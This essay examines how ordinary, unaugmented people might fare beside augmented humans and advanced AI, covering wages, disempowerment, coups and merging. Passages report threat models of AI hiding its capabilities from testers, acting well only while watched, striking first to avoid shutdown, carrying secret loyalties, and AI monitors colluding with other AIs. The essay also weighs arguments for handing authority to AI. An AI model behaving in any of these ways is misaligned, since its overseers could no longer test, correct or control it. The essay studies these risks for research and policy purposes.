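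Teams of mixed ability are more viable when colleagues can catch a mistake before the next stage begins. The most able workers then do the last stages, where a mistake would destroy the most value, and less able workers do the early ones. Kremer's example is Rembrandt's workshop, where one assistant prepared the canvas, another painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands if the rest was good enough. Unaugmented people might similarly do early drafts for augmented colleagues, at lower pay.

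How well someone shut out of the best teams would live depends on what other work there is. Garett Jones's *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector* adds a "foolproof" sector, which includes gardening, cleaning and basic accounting, where two mediocre workers can do as much as one excellent one. Suppose able workers have a quality of 1 and the others 0.9. In an O-ring firm with two tasks, a pair of less able workers produces 81% as much as an able pair. In gardening, each produces 90% as much as an able worker, so they become gardeners. Some able people work as gardeners too, and since they could move to an O-ring firm, their clients have to pay them what such a firm would. A less able gardener does 90% as much work, so earns 90% of that wage.

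Jones built the model to explain why one more IQ point goes with about 1% more income for an individual, while one more point of average IQ goes with 6% to 7% more output per worker for a country. *O-ring and foolproof sectors* (Collins, 2013) explains the same idea plainly. The national IQ figures have been heavily criticized because those for many poor countries rest on small or unrepresentative samples, and because wealth can raise scores as well as the reverse. But the mechanism doesn't depend on these figures. A British barber earns far more than an Indian barber, and it is hard to believe that he cuts hair that much better. An unaugmented barber's living standard might rise for the same reason in a city of prosperous augmented people.

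A large gap in ability weakens this protection. An unaugmented gardener who did a fiftieth as much work as an augmented one would earn a fiftieth of his pay. If augmented people earned so much in O-ring firms that none of them still gardened, her wage would no longer be tied to theirs. Jones calls this a "Two Nations" economy. Her pay would then depend on how many other people wanted foolproof jobs, and further gains by augmented people would widen the pay gap without making her richer or poorer. Cheap gardening robots would make her poorer, just as a vast number of new gardeners would.

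### Machines as extra workers

The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz start from roughly that case. They treat machine labour as a perfect substitute for human labour and add the two together. A numerical example with made-up figures shows the consequences.

Suppose output is the square root of the product of capital and labour. With 100 units of capital and 100 workers, output is 100. Workers as a group and owners of capital each get half, so each worker earns 0.5. If machines that do the work of 300 people are added, output doubles to 200, but each unit of labour earns only 0.25, so the human workers' total pay falls from 50 to 25. The owners of capital receive 100 instead of 50.

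In the long run, investors respond to such high returns by accumulating more capital. If capital also grows to 400, output rises to 400 and the wage recovers to 0.5. The workers earn 50 again, but this is now an eighth of all income instead of half. Korinek and Stiglitz note that this would not be too bad for workers who care only about their absolute income.

Wages cannot recover when the scarce input is land, because nobody can accumulate four times as much of it. Landowners keep the gain. More expensive housing can hurt workers even if their wages, measured in manufactured goods, do not fall. In Korinek and Stiglitz's example, workers move to the edge of the city and spend more time commuting.

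They also apply this reasoning to human augmentation. If people could buy intelligence, the rich would have strong reasons to keep buying more, because other rich people might overtake them. Everyone else would have to use technology in the public domain, which would fall further behind the best available as innovation sped up. Eventually the richest enhanced people might be so much more productive that, for economic purposes, they resembled a separate species of intelligent machine.

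Unenhanced people would then face something like the conditions Thomas Malthus described in 1798, when he argued that population grows until scarce resources hold it back. At first they would gain from trade, since machines and enhanced minds would make many things cheaper and would mostly compete for materials that ordinary people hardly use, such as silicon. Later, as the machines and enhanced minds multiplied, they would bid up the price of land and energy. The number of ordinary people could fall even without starvation, if more and more couples decided that they could not afford the space and education they wanted for their children.

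This outcome depends heavily on who owns what. Korinek and Stiglitz consider what would happen if humans did not or could not own the machines. As long as people own them, the rents go to people, though perhaps to very few. Augmented people pose a harder problem because they would own themselves and their earnings, and no decent law could change that. The problem is easier in that their numbers would grow more slowly than those of machines. Computers become cheaper to make every year, but augmented children would take about as long to grow up as other children. Augmented people would therefore increase demand for land mainly by spending more per person.

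Korinek and Stiglitz suggest two remedies. Many ordinary people start out owning land and other scarce things, so a law against selling these to machines would preserve a kind of human "reservation". A government could instead pay people an income that rises with the price of land and energy. Such protection would work only as long as the more capable minds respected property rights. In UVA Darden's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Korinek calls securing a fair share of resources for humans "one of the biggest challenges for humanity".

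### Wages tied to the cost of computing

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) gives a more detailed account of an economy in which computers can do everything. Restrepo defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as knowing how to do all human work with computers, given enough computing power, and assumes that computing power grows without limit. Some work is a bottleneck, meaning that the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. Producing energy and advancing science are probably examples. Other work, such as live performance, is supplementary, meaning that growth can continue even if the amount stays fixed.

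His first result is that machines eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work. The amount of human work is fixed while computing power grows, so any essential task left to humans alone would hold back everything else, and putting machines on it would be worthwhile. Ricardo might lead us to expect that people would specialise in some essential tasks and machines in others, but when one trading partner is large enough, it produces both goods and sets their relative price, as the machines did with meals.

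Wages then depend on what it would cost to replace a person. Suppose the computing power needed to do an accountant's work rents for 30,000 a year. No firm will pay an accountant more than that, because it could rent the computing power instead. Competing firms will not pay her much less, because hiring her frees computing power that can earn 30,000 elsewhere. Supplementary workers earn less than it would cost to replace them, since otherwise somebody would automate their jobs too. So a singer may keep her work indefinitely without sharing in economic growth.

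Labour's share of income therefore falls towards zero. In Restrepo's model it cannot exceed the share of human brains in all computing power, with brains valued at the cost of replacing their work. He cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second for one brain, and 10⁵⁴ for all the computers the economy might one day have. On those figures, eight billion people would be a negligible part of the total. But the 2023 estimate he uses for the world's computers is only about 10²¹, at least 80,000 times less than all human brains together. If computing power doubled every year from there, it would match the brains' total in 16 to 23 years. The comparison is crude, because a machine may need far less computing than a brain to do the same job, which would make the cap on wages lower and bring it into effect sooner.

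A shrinking share of a growing total can still be a larger amount. Restrepo argues that total wages would be no lower than before AGI:

1. In a competitive economy, no rearrangement of workers can increase output.
2. One possible rearrangement is to move a representative 1% of workers into a zone without AGI, where they produce as people did before.
3. Those workers would then produce 1% of the old total of wages.
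4. The rest of the economy would lose what they had been contributing, which is 1% of the new total.
5. Since the move cannot increase output, the new total must be at least as large as the old one.

This applies the option of working alone to a whole workforce, and it has the same weakness. The zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for land and energy. Restrepo acknowledges this but thinks the danger is limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of both. He adds that even if it did not, the combined income from wages and land would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". Humanity as a whole does own them, but many individuals, such as tenants, own no land, so the total can rise while everyone who lives by wages alone gets poorer.

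Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* is much more pessimistic about land and energy, which it predicts will become the main constraints as technological progress slows in the long run. It estimates a 1 in 3 chance that within 20 years wages will fall below what a person needs to survive, and a 2 in 3 chance that this will happen within 100 years. These figures are one analyst's judgement, not the output of a model. The essay also stresses that people could still live well if they had income besides wages.

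The total also doesn't show differences between workers during the transition. If computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful and automation is limited by software, a worker's pay can collapse as soon as a program can do the last task that only people like her could do. Workers whose tasks can't yet be automated may meanwhile earn a large premium. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, call Restrepo's predictions about a world with AGI and abundant computing "striking", but a fifty-year-old worker would first have to live through the transition to that world.

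Restrepo's model does not include augmented people. They would probably push wages down less than data centres would, because an augmented accountant still has only 24 hours in a day and nobody can copy him overnight. But if an AI tool augmented him, much of his advantage would come from computing, and an unaugmented accountant's pay would again depend on the cost of computing.

### Augmenting workers or replacing them

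In all these models, more capable minds or machines arrive from outside and nobody chooses what kind to build. Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, argues that this choice matters because technology that automates workers' existing tasks can replace them, while technology that augments workers lets them do new things, so employers still need them and they can bargain for a share of the gains. For example, an employer will pay more for a worker with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel. Jet engines let each pilot carry far more passengers, and air travel grew so much that airlines needed more pilots. Median wages have grown more than tenfold since 1820, which Brynjolfsson takes as a sign that augmentation has mattered more than automation for most of that time.

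He also thinks augmentation creates more value than automation. If the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had unlimited clay pots and plenty of leisure, but no modern medicine. Researchers and managers nevertheless prefer to automate. A researcher who copies a human skill knows in advance that the task is possible, and a manager can see at once how much money a cheaper replacement saves. Neither bears the harm to a town where many people lose their jobs.

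The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb have objected that automating one person's task can augment somebody else. Satellite navigation automated the knowledge of streets that London taxi drivers spend years acquiring, which let many people without that knowledge drive for a living. Discouraging this automation might have protected the taxi drivers, a well-paid minority, at the expense of a larger and poorer group. Experiments can test whether AI help narrows or widens gaps between workers in practice.

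Brynjolfsson's distinction is also less reassuring for unaugmented people than for workers in general. The bulldozer raised its driver's pay but did nothing for the men with shovels he replaced. An augmenting technology protects those who have it, and the better it works, the more the rest may lose, so Brynjolfsson's case for augmentation is also a case for wide access to it. If Restrepo is right about what computers will eventually be able to do, favouring augmentation might only delay automation, though a twenty-year delay would cover much of a working life.

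Brynjolfsson's deeper concern is power. Until now, most useful knowledge has been in people's heads, where employers can't own it, and no one person could know enough to run even a medium-sized business. Owners have therefore had to share decisions with the people who had the knowledge. Once that knowledge is in a computer, somebody can buy and concentrate it. A fully automated economy could still support everyone generously, but people who lived on payments would have little means of resisting if the owners decided to stop paying. Strikes work because employers need the strikers' labor. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working today, but that in an economy run by AGI "we would not be missed".

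## Why more capable minds might disregard ordinary people, and the replies

People might still be treated well in an economy that did not need them, depending on the aims of whoever or whatever runs it. Writers have described three different ways this could go wrong. Machines with aims of their own might harm people as a side effect. Institutions might gradually stop serving people they no longer need, without anyone intending it. Or a few humans might deliberately seize control, using machines in place of soldiers and officials. A remedy for one of these dangers can make another worse. An AI that always obeyed its owner would not pursue aims of its own, but it would also help an owner who wanted to seize power.

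### Indifference

Gorillas are stronger than people, yet their survival depends almost entirely on human decisions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell used this example in *Human Compatible* (2019) to ask how humans could keep power over machines more intelligent than themselves. Most of the people who cleared gorilla forests wanted timber and farmland and had nothing against gorillas.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, turn this worry into a prediction in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument goes roughly like this:

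1. Developers do not write an AI's motives line by line. They train a huge network until it behaves well on the tasks they set, and they cannot read its aims off the result.
2. Training of this kind tends to produce aims that fit the intended ones during training and depart from them once the system has new options.
3. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more energy, more materials and nobody able to switch the system off.
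4. For very few possible aims is a world of healthy, free people the best means.
5. A system far more capable than humanity would therefore take the resources that people live on, and people could not stop it.

Their example for step 2 is the human taste for sweet things. Natural selection favoured ancestors who sought energy-rich food, and their descendants invented sweeteners that contain no energy. The argument doesn't require hatred, because a system that covered the farmland with power stations would starve people even if it had no view about them.

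The animal comparison supports part of this by showing that a weaker species can suffer terribly from a stronger one that bears it no ill will. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) adds examples of very unequal partnerships that last. Mitochondria, which supply energy inside our cells, descend from free-living bacteria and have survived because the cell needs them. One single-celled organism, *Monocercomonoides*, lost its mitochondrion after acquiring another way to do an essential job the mitochondrion had done. Farm animals survive in enormous numbers, on terms that farmers set. Mountain gorillas have recovered from about 250 in the 1980s to more than a thousand because some people care about them, so a little concern from a much stronger species can help a weaker one recover, although people still decide where the gorillas' park boundary runs.

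The comparison with gorillas fails in an important respect. AI developers design their systems, choose their temperament, test them, and retrain the ones that misbehave, while gorillas could do none of this with the first humans. Russell himself proposes building machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences and which remain uncertain what those preferences are. Such a machine has a reason to let people correct it, since corrections help it learn what they want.

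Yudkowsky and Soares answer that tests measure behaviour, and that a capable system with other aims would behave well while people were testing it. Mohseni shows that even a well-meaning system could have a reason to mislead its testers. If developers would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, and hiding ability takes little effort and is hard to detect, then every highly capable AI that values continuing to run does better by hiding its ability, whatever its other aims. Testers would then no longer learn how capable the systems were, just when people needed to know.

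So the argument depends mainly on step 2, and on how far training departs from what developers intend. Evolution is a poor guide to the size of that error, because developers can inspect what they train and start again if they dislike it, which natural selection could not do. But developers who can inspect only behaviour are not well placed to catch errors either. The argument makes a strong case that the risk is serious, but it does not establish the near-certainty in the book's title.

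Augmented people would start with a human upbringing and human attachments, so step 2 is a much weaker argument in their case. They could still be indifferent to unaugmented people, like the hypothetical dome-builders, who had familiar aims but polluted everything outside their walls.

#### Whether people would be cheap to keep

Some critics accept that machines may have strange aims but question why such machines would interfere with us. AI could make the economy so large that looking after everyone would take a tiny fraction of it. Matthew Barnett has argued that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them.

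Mohseni tests this with a simple model in which people and an AI divide one unit of resources. Suppose AI has made resources four times as productive in human hands, so that people need a quarter of the total to live as well as they did before. An AI that needs no human help loses some of its own output with every bit it leaves them. It will leave them a quarter only if it gives enough weight to human welfare, on a scale from 0 to 1. That weight must be at least

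κ*x* / (κ*x* + *b*)

where *x* is the share people need, *b* is human welfare before AI (0.63 on the model's scale), and κ is how much the AI can achieve with one unit of resources. With *x* at a quarter, the minimum weight is 0.28 when κ is 1, 0.80 when κ is 10, and 0.98 when κ is 100. These figures depend on the units in which one measures welfare and achievement, so only the trend means anything. The more an AI could do with a field, the more it must care about people before it leaves the field to them.

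The trend holds only if the AI's goals are insatiable. If its goals were finite, or if technology reduced the share people needed as fast as the AI's abilities grew, the required weight would stop rising. Barnett's reply would then work for living standards, but less well for power, because people may also want to be able to correct the AI, and having limited goals doesn't give an AI a reason to accept correction.

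### Losing influence without an enemy

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose power without a sudden betrayal by machines. It argues that states, economies and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they could not run without them. Governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, firms needed workers, and ideas needed people to pass them on. If machines can do all of this more cheaply, states, economies and cultures will be under less pressure to serve people.

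In a hypothetical country, the government raises most of its revenue by taxing workers' pay and spending. Firms replace staff with AI one department at a time, because a firm that refuses loses business to one that doesn't. They then replace managers too, because decisions take longer when a human must approve each one. After fifteen years, most of the government's revenue comes from a few companies that own data centres.

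The culture changes too, as AI systems write most of the songs and news and many people's closest confidant is a program. Until now, beliefs that left their followers unable to work or raise children tended to die out with them. AI could keep producing and spreading such beliefs no matter how badly the followers did.

The state then has less reason to listen to ordinary people. A strike by nurses no longer closes hospitals, and a tax revolt by households barely affects the budget. Officials use AI to draft laws and advise ministers on what the law is, and a minister who overrules that advice looks reckless.

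Each change also reinforces the others. Companies that supply the revenue can ask for laws that favour automation. Wealth pays for more AI-made culture, some of which tells people that human decisions are slow and dangerous, and voters who believe it will accept further automation in government. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a possible outcome in which people stay numerous and prosperous but permanently lose influence over the direction of civilisation. Elections could continue throughout. The loss counts as permanent only if people have no realistic way to recover their influence.

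Augmentation might begin the process. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use chatbots in practice, expects humans to compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI acting alone. If those teams win because they are efficient, but their output drifts away from what people value, important work will no longer fully reflect human values even while humans still do part of it.

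#### How good the comparison with oil is

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine made a related argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Governments build schools and keep courts honest partly because educated, secure citizens produce more for them to tax. Rulers who depend on oil revenue lack this incentive, and many neglect their people. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that depend on AI revenue to behave similarly or perhaps worse, since oil runs out and AI keeps improving.

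Many studies have examined whether oil does this. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, finds robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. Of 104 countries that could have moved from authoritarian rule to democracy between 1960 and 2008, none with more oil and gas income than Mexico did so successfully. Among studies of existing democracies, some find that oil helps them survive, others find no effect, and a few suggest that the effect depends on how strong their institutions were to begin with.

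Even the finding about autocracies is disputed. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2008) followed individual countries over time instead of comparing countries with each other, and found no link between dependence on oil or minerals and damage to democracy. Andersen and Ross note that Haber and Menaldo's later analysis used data going back to 1800. Ross places the effect on authoritarian rule after the 1970s, so an average over such a long period could hide it. He also points out that bad government discourages drilling, which would make the curse look smaller than it is. I trust the comparison much more as evidence that AI revenue could entrench a dictatorship than as evidence that it would ruin a working democracy.

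Oil states also differ greatly in how they treat their people. In *From Rents to Welfare*, Eibl and Hertog (2023) compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, two poor autocracies that came to have similar resource income per head. Oman cut child mortality from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010. Eibl and Hertog argue that Oman's rulers spent money on welfare because an organised movement was trying to overthrow them. Across many oil-rich countries, they find that secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher in the 15 years after such a threat began than in countries without one. Separatist movements had no such effect, because schools and clinics seldom placate people who want their own country.

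If rulers are generous because they fear revolt, AI may be worse for ordinary people than oil. A sultan has to worry that his soldiers will refuse to fire on their relatives. Drago and Laine suggest that surveillance and autonomous drones could remove that worry. They think it is safer to follow Norway, which had a stable democracy and honest officials before it found oil and now holds more than $300,000 per citizen in a national fund. A country would need such institutions before AI revenue replaced wages.

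#### Who would lose control

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, doubts that gradual disempowerment would reach everyone. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he accepts that human wages may disappear but points out that machines would not automatically own anything. If machines earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. AI advisers could invest for them, and governments could tax AI earnings. Humans with money would also decide which culture to buy.

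The argument is even harder to make for the leaders of powerful states and AI companies. If AI reliably told them the truth, they would see their own loss of power coming, and only a few dozen of them would need to coordinate. Davidson therefore thinks the argument is convincing only if AI fails to serve human interests or a small human elite ends up in charge. He guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

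Defenders of the argument reply that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. A worker who loses her savings can go back to work, but a shareholder whose labour is worthless has no other way to earn a living if she loses her shares. People can also keep formal power after losing control. British tax officials still collect revenue in the King's name, but the King does not decide how ministers spend it. That example also helps the sceptics, though, because English kings lost their power through a civil war, an execution and the fear of another, rather than through a gradual drift.

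Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, mainly objects that gradual scenarios leave out conflict. They include the feedback that makes matters worse but not the feedback that would slow the decline, such as political movements that form because people see what is happening. Societies in these scenarios slide towards disaster without serious opposition, which has seldom happened with past disruptive technologies. Davidson similarly expects that people could respond as problems appear. But strikes are most effective while the strikers still have jobs, so people who wait for unmistakable evidence before they resist may have little left to withhold.

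Davidson's reply is persuasive about presidents and large shareholders, but it offers much less to an unaugmented person who rents her home and owns no shares. She would lose her influence just as completely if power went to an elite as she would if it went to machines.

### A few people with loyal machines

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow to take over the government. Commanders of elite units refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Seizing and keeping power has always taken the cooperation of many people, any of whom might refuse. *AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators rely on others, because armies need personnel and governments need civil servants.

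Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this protection in established democracies too. They consider systems that outperform the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, and describe three ways this could happen.

A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI that is loyal to him personally. Each replacement might look like an ordinary efficiency measure, and he would not need to plot until the human staff were gone. Someone inside an AI company could also build a secret loyalty into a system that other people installed in the army or the civil service. The system might work faultlessly for years. Or a few senior people could have sole access to an AI far more capable than everyone else's and use it for planning, persuasion and cyberattacks until they were strong enough to act.

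The argument applies even if AI has no aims of its own. The better developers become at making systems obey, the more useful those systems are to someone plotting to seize power, unless the systems also refuse certain orders. A machine designed not to fire on a crowd could refuse more reliably than a frightened conscript. But somebody must decide which orders it refuses, and a president who can change that list could still make it fire.

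Davidson and colleagues propose that AI projects write and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most advanced systems with several other parties so that no small group has sole use of them. They also propose that governments set principles for their own use of advanced AI, supervise the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that a plotter would have to corrupt more than one.

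Most of these measures restrain the people who would have to adopt them, so they are much easier to introduce before anyone is close to having the power to ignore them. Sharing the best systems protects against a coup, but it does so by spreading capable AI more widely, which is a drawback for anyone who thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are even partly right.

Plotters would also face opponents with AI of their own, and a head start of a few months might not be enough. If the plotters won, they would still have at least some human sympathies, and they could afford to be generous because they would control a vastly richer economy. Ordinary people would lose their power, but their living standards might well rise.

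### Hopes for living alongside stronger minds

Several writers expect ordinary people to do reasonably well alongside far more capable minds, but they disagree about what would restrain those minds. Their proposals range from law to curiosity.

#### Law and property

Robin Hanson describes a world of emulated minds, or "ems", in *The Age of Em* (2016). Ems copy themselves by the billion, wages fall to the cost of running an em, and the economy doubles every month or so. Biological humans cannot compete for work, but they begin the era owning most of the land and shares. Even a small stake in an economy growing that fast soon becomes a fortune, so they live as comfortable retirees. People who start with no property, insurance or generous relatives may starve.

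Hanson expects ems to leave human property alone for the same reason that workers today don't rob pensioners, who are often weaker and richer than they are. Ems would use contracts and courts to keep the peace among themselves, and if they confiscated human assets, every em would have to worry that its own could be taken next. Hanson therefore thinks a law that all sides accept matters more than whether the new minds share our values.

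This restraint depends on ems being unable to separate their own rights from ours. European settlers in North America easily made that separation, strictly enforcing property law among themselves while taking land from the people already living there. Ems would also be tempted to set up separate courts because of their speed. A typical em in Hanson's account thinks about a thousand times faster than a human, so waiting a week for a human to answer a letter would feel like 19 years. The protection is strongest if human and em property are thoroughly mixed, for instance through shares in the same companies, because a thief could not then take one without damaging the other.

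Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, begins with James Madison's question of whether "parchment barriers" are enough to restrain power. Mohseni gives a similar warning about Hanson's argument. If a law still binds after people have lost all means of retaliating, either another AI or a constraint inside the stronger AI must be enforcing it. The question of what the machines care about then applies to the enforcer.

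#### Rights and trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose protecting people by giving AI systems some legal rights. They start from the possibility that people may switch off an AI whose aims differ from theirs. The AI then has reason to disable people first, and people who realise this have more reason to act quickly. Each side does better by striking first, though both would prefer peace.

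Promising not to switch AIs off would not help much, because an AI could not rely on the promise. Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue. An AI could then sell its work and keep the payment, and people would also gain from each exchange. After thousands of small deals, each side would lose a valuable relationship by attacking.

What restrains the AI here is the value of future trade, so Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable systems, which "may simply not need anything from humans". Mohseni's model indicates roughly when that point arrives. An AI with no concern for people will accept a deal that leaves them better off than before AI only if

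*x* < (1 − θ) + γ

Here *x* is again the share of resources people need, θ is the fraction of its full output the AI could produce without them, and γ is the fraction they could make it lose in a conflict. Suppose people need a quarter of resources. If the AI could produce 60% of its output alone, it might concede up to 40% of resources to keep human help, which is enough for a deal. If it could produce 90% alone, it would concede at most 10%, which is too little for a deal based on trade alone. If people could also destroy 20% of its output, the most it would concede would rise to 30%, and a deal would be possible again. But if the AI's output then grew tenfold while the damage people could do stayed the same, γ would fall to 2%, and the AI would concede at most 12%, less than people need.

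Suppliers whom nobody can replace have the bargaining power in such a trade. A million people who can all do the same job will undercut one another, while the owner of the only factory that makes an essential chip can demand a lot in return. Trade with AI might therefore protect the factory owner long after it stops protecting everyone else.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes letting AI agents act through corporations. It considers the objection that this would speed up the gradual disempowerment of humans, and replies that voters could ban AI from critical sectors or allow an AI corporation to grow only as it built a record of trustworthiness. These rules are sensible, but they assume that the state still responds to voters.

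In Mohseni's account, people may halt AI development if they expect a worse bargain with AI later, even when both sides would gain from continuing on fair terms. A binding promise from the AI would remove that fear, but the future AI may be able to outwit whatever enforces the promise. People would get better terms by making the bargain while machines still depended on them.

#### Shared understanding

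In *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (2022), the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues propose a network in which humans and many kinds of AI take part, rather than one enormous mind. Their theory, active inference, treats an intelligent agent as something that builds a model of its surroundings and acts to reduce its uncertainty about them. Other agents are an important part of those surroundings, so each agent does better by modelling the others' points of view. They want to design a common language in which humans and machines can share what they believe and how sure they are of it.

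In such a network, a farmer who knew her own soil would be worth consulting however clever the other members were. Their interest in what she knew would restrain them from disregarding her, but that restraint would weaken if sensors in the field gave them better information than she could.

An agent can also understand someone and still use them. A good poker player models her opponents closely in order to take their money. And an agent that wants to be surprised less often can confine other agents as well as listen to them, since a caged animal is much more predictable than one in a forest. The proposal is a promising design for cooperation among minds that already want to cooperate, but it gives other minds little reason to start.

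#### Wider concern

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, approaches the problem by comparing the kinds of minds that could exist. He describes each by its "cognitive light cone", the reach in space and time of the largest goals it can pursue. A bacterium pursues sugar a tiny distance away over the next few minutes. A dog can pursue much larger goals, but not ones that extend to next year or the next town, while humans can work for results they will not live to see.

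Levin expects evolution and engineering to produce many unfamiliar beings, including heavily modified humans and hybrids of tissue and machine. He argues that people should ask what such a being can care about rather than dismiss it for what it is made of or how it began. He and several co-authors have also suggested that intelligence grows along with the range of things a mind can care about. If so, the most capable minds might have the widest concern, and this would benefit unaugmented humans, who would then be the unfamiliar ones.

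This is an ethical outlook, and nothing outside the stronger mind enforces it. It is addressed first to humans, who are currently the stronger party in most such encounters. The suggested link between intelligence and concern is also doubtful. A general who plans a war across a continent has an immense cognitive light cone, but the general's goal need not include the interests of anyone who lives there.

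Even if some AIs did care about people, those AIs might not last. Mohseni considers a population in which AIs multiply in proportion to the resources they keep. Caring systems leave 10% to humans and uncaring ones leave nothing. If monitors catch half of the uncaring systems and fine them 10% of their resources, the average penalty is 5%, less than the 10% that caring systems give up, so uncaring systems spread. A 30% fine raises the average penalty to 15% and stops them from spreading. But if the monitors are AIs from the same population, uncaring monitors may let other uncaring systems go unpunished. In that case, even with the 30% fine, uncaring systems take over once they make up more than a third of the population.

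### The dispute of November 2026

Until recently, mostly academics argued about handing power to machines. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by Axios on 25 November 2026, that the heads of the leading AI companies were now arguing about it. According to people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic, some employees there think that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The case for doing so resembles the case for self-driving cars. If a machine demonstrably prevents more deaths than a person would, insisting that a person stay in control looks irrational, or even wrong.

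Mills also collected earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had said in February that people would really want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", but that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they decided worse. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, who heads OpenAI's strategic futures team, told Mills that it was extremely common for people working on AI safety to expect a handover, and that not all of them welcomed it.

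Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports for Newsweek that Amodei compared the question to old arguments for autocracy. Rule by one person may be quicker, he argued, but speed does not justify giving up self-determination. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and he accused unnamed rivals of using phrases about human control for commercial and political advantage while building much the same products as everyone else. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei. Axios stood by its story, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei's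 post did not address his previous remarks.

Altman and Amodei disagree less than their exchange suggests. Altman has called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", which is close to Amodei's stated view, and both their companies sell systems that take over more work every year. Their serious disagreement is with people who think a handover could be good, such as Davidson, who thinks so on the condition that the AI really is aligned. He argues that humans are often selfish and incompetent, and that if a well-aligned AI would pursue people's interests better than they can, refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake. This is a reasonable view about living standards, but people would have to trust that the AI is aligned, and after the handover they may no longer be able to check.

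Amodei's own defence rests on a distinction between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The distinction is clear for a car but much less clear in a tax office. AI might assess each return, hear the appeals, and then draft next year's rules to fix the problems with this year's. Each of these is a task, and the minister may sign off on all of them, yet before long nobody in the office could explain to a citizen why she owes a particular amount.

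## Whether augmenting people would protect them or add to the danger

People who approve AI work they can't follow could ask for slower AI or try to become faster themselves. Several prominent people recommend the second course for humanity. Elon Musk and Sam Altman want people to merge with machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who spent about a decade researching AI safety, would rather raise human intelligence biologically so that people could handle AI wisely. Merging with machines would mostly protect those who do it, while the biological approach might also protect people who remain unaugmented.

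### Merging with machines

Musk expects any technology that speeds up human communication to improve alignment, meaning the match between what machines do and what people want. According to 每日经济新闻's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026), he told Chinese state television in September 2026 that people communicate at no more than about 100 bits a second, while computers exchange trillions. In his view, even a friendly AI would find talking to us like talking to a tree. 快科技's *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026) adds that Neuralink's final aim is symbiosis with AI, and that Musk concedes present devices are far slower than the ones he has in mind.

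By Musk's figures, machines communicate at least ten billion times faster than people. An implant that made a person a thousand times faster would still leave her at least ten million times slower, so it could not make her the machine's equal. It might help her direct a machine, but instructions can be short, as when a passenger gives a taxi driver an address. Extra speed helps a person communicate what she wants, but it helps much less with deciding what to want or judging whether the machine's plan would achieve it.

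Altman, in *The Merge*, a 2017 essay, argues from conflict instead:

1. People will build superhuman AI, and probably nobody can stop it.
2. If two species both want to dominate the planet and only one can, they will fight.
3. It would be better to have one team whose members all care about each other's well-being.
4. A merge is therefore probably our best case. Otherwise we may turn out to be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then has nothing more to do.

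Altman says a merge might mean electrodes in the brain or just a close friendship with a chatbot. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* objects that befriending a chatbot hardly counts as merging. Friendship would also do nothing about step 2, since friends can want the same thing and fight over it. And if most people declined to merge, the conflict Altman wanted to avoid would be between the merged and everyone else.

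His evidence that the merge has begun also raises a problem for his case. He writes that phones direct what we do and that he found it very hard to resist the algorithms. This describes people losing control to software, and a closer connection could make that loss worse. The essay doesn't explain whether the person or the software would make the decisions after a merge, which an account of merging needs to do.

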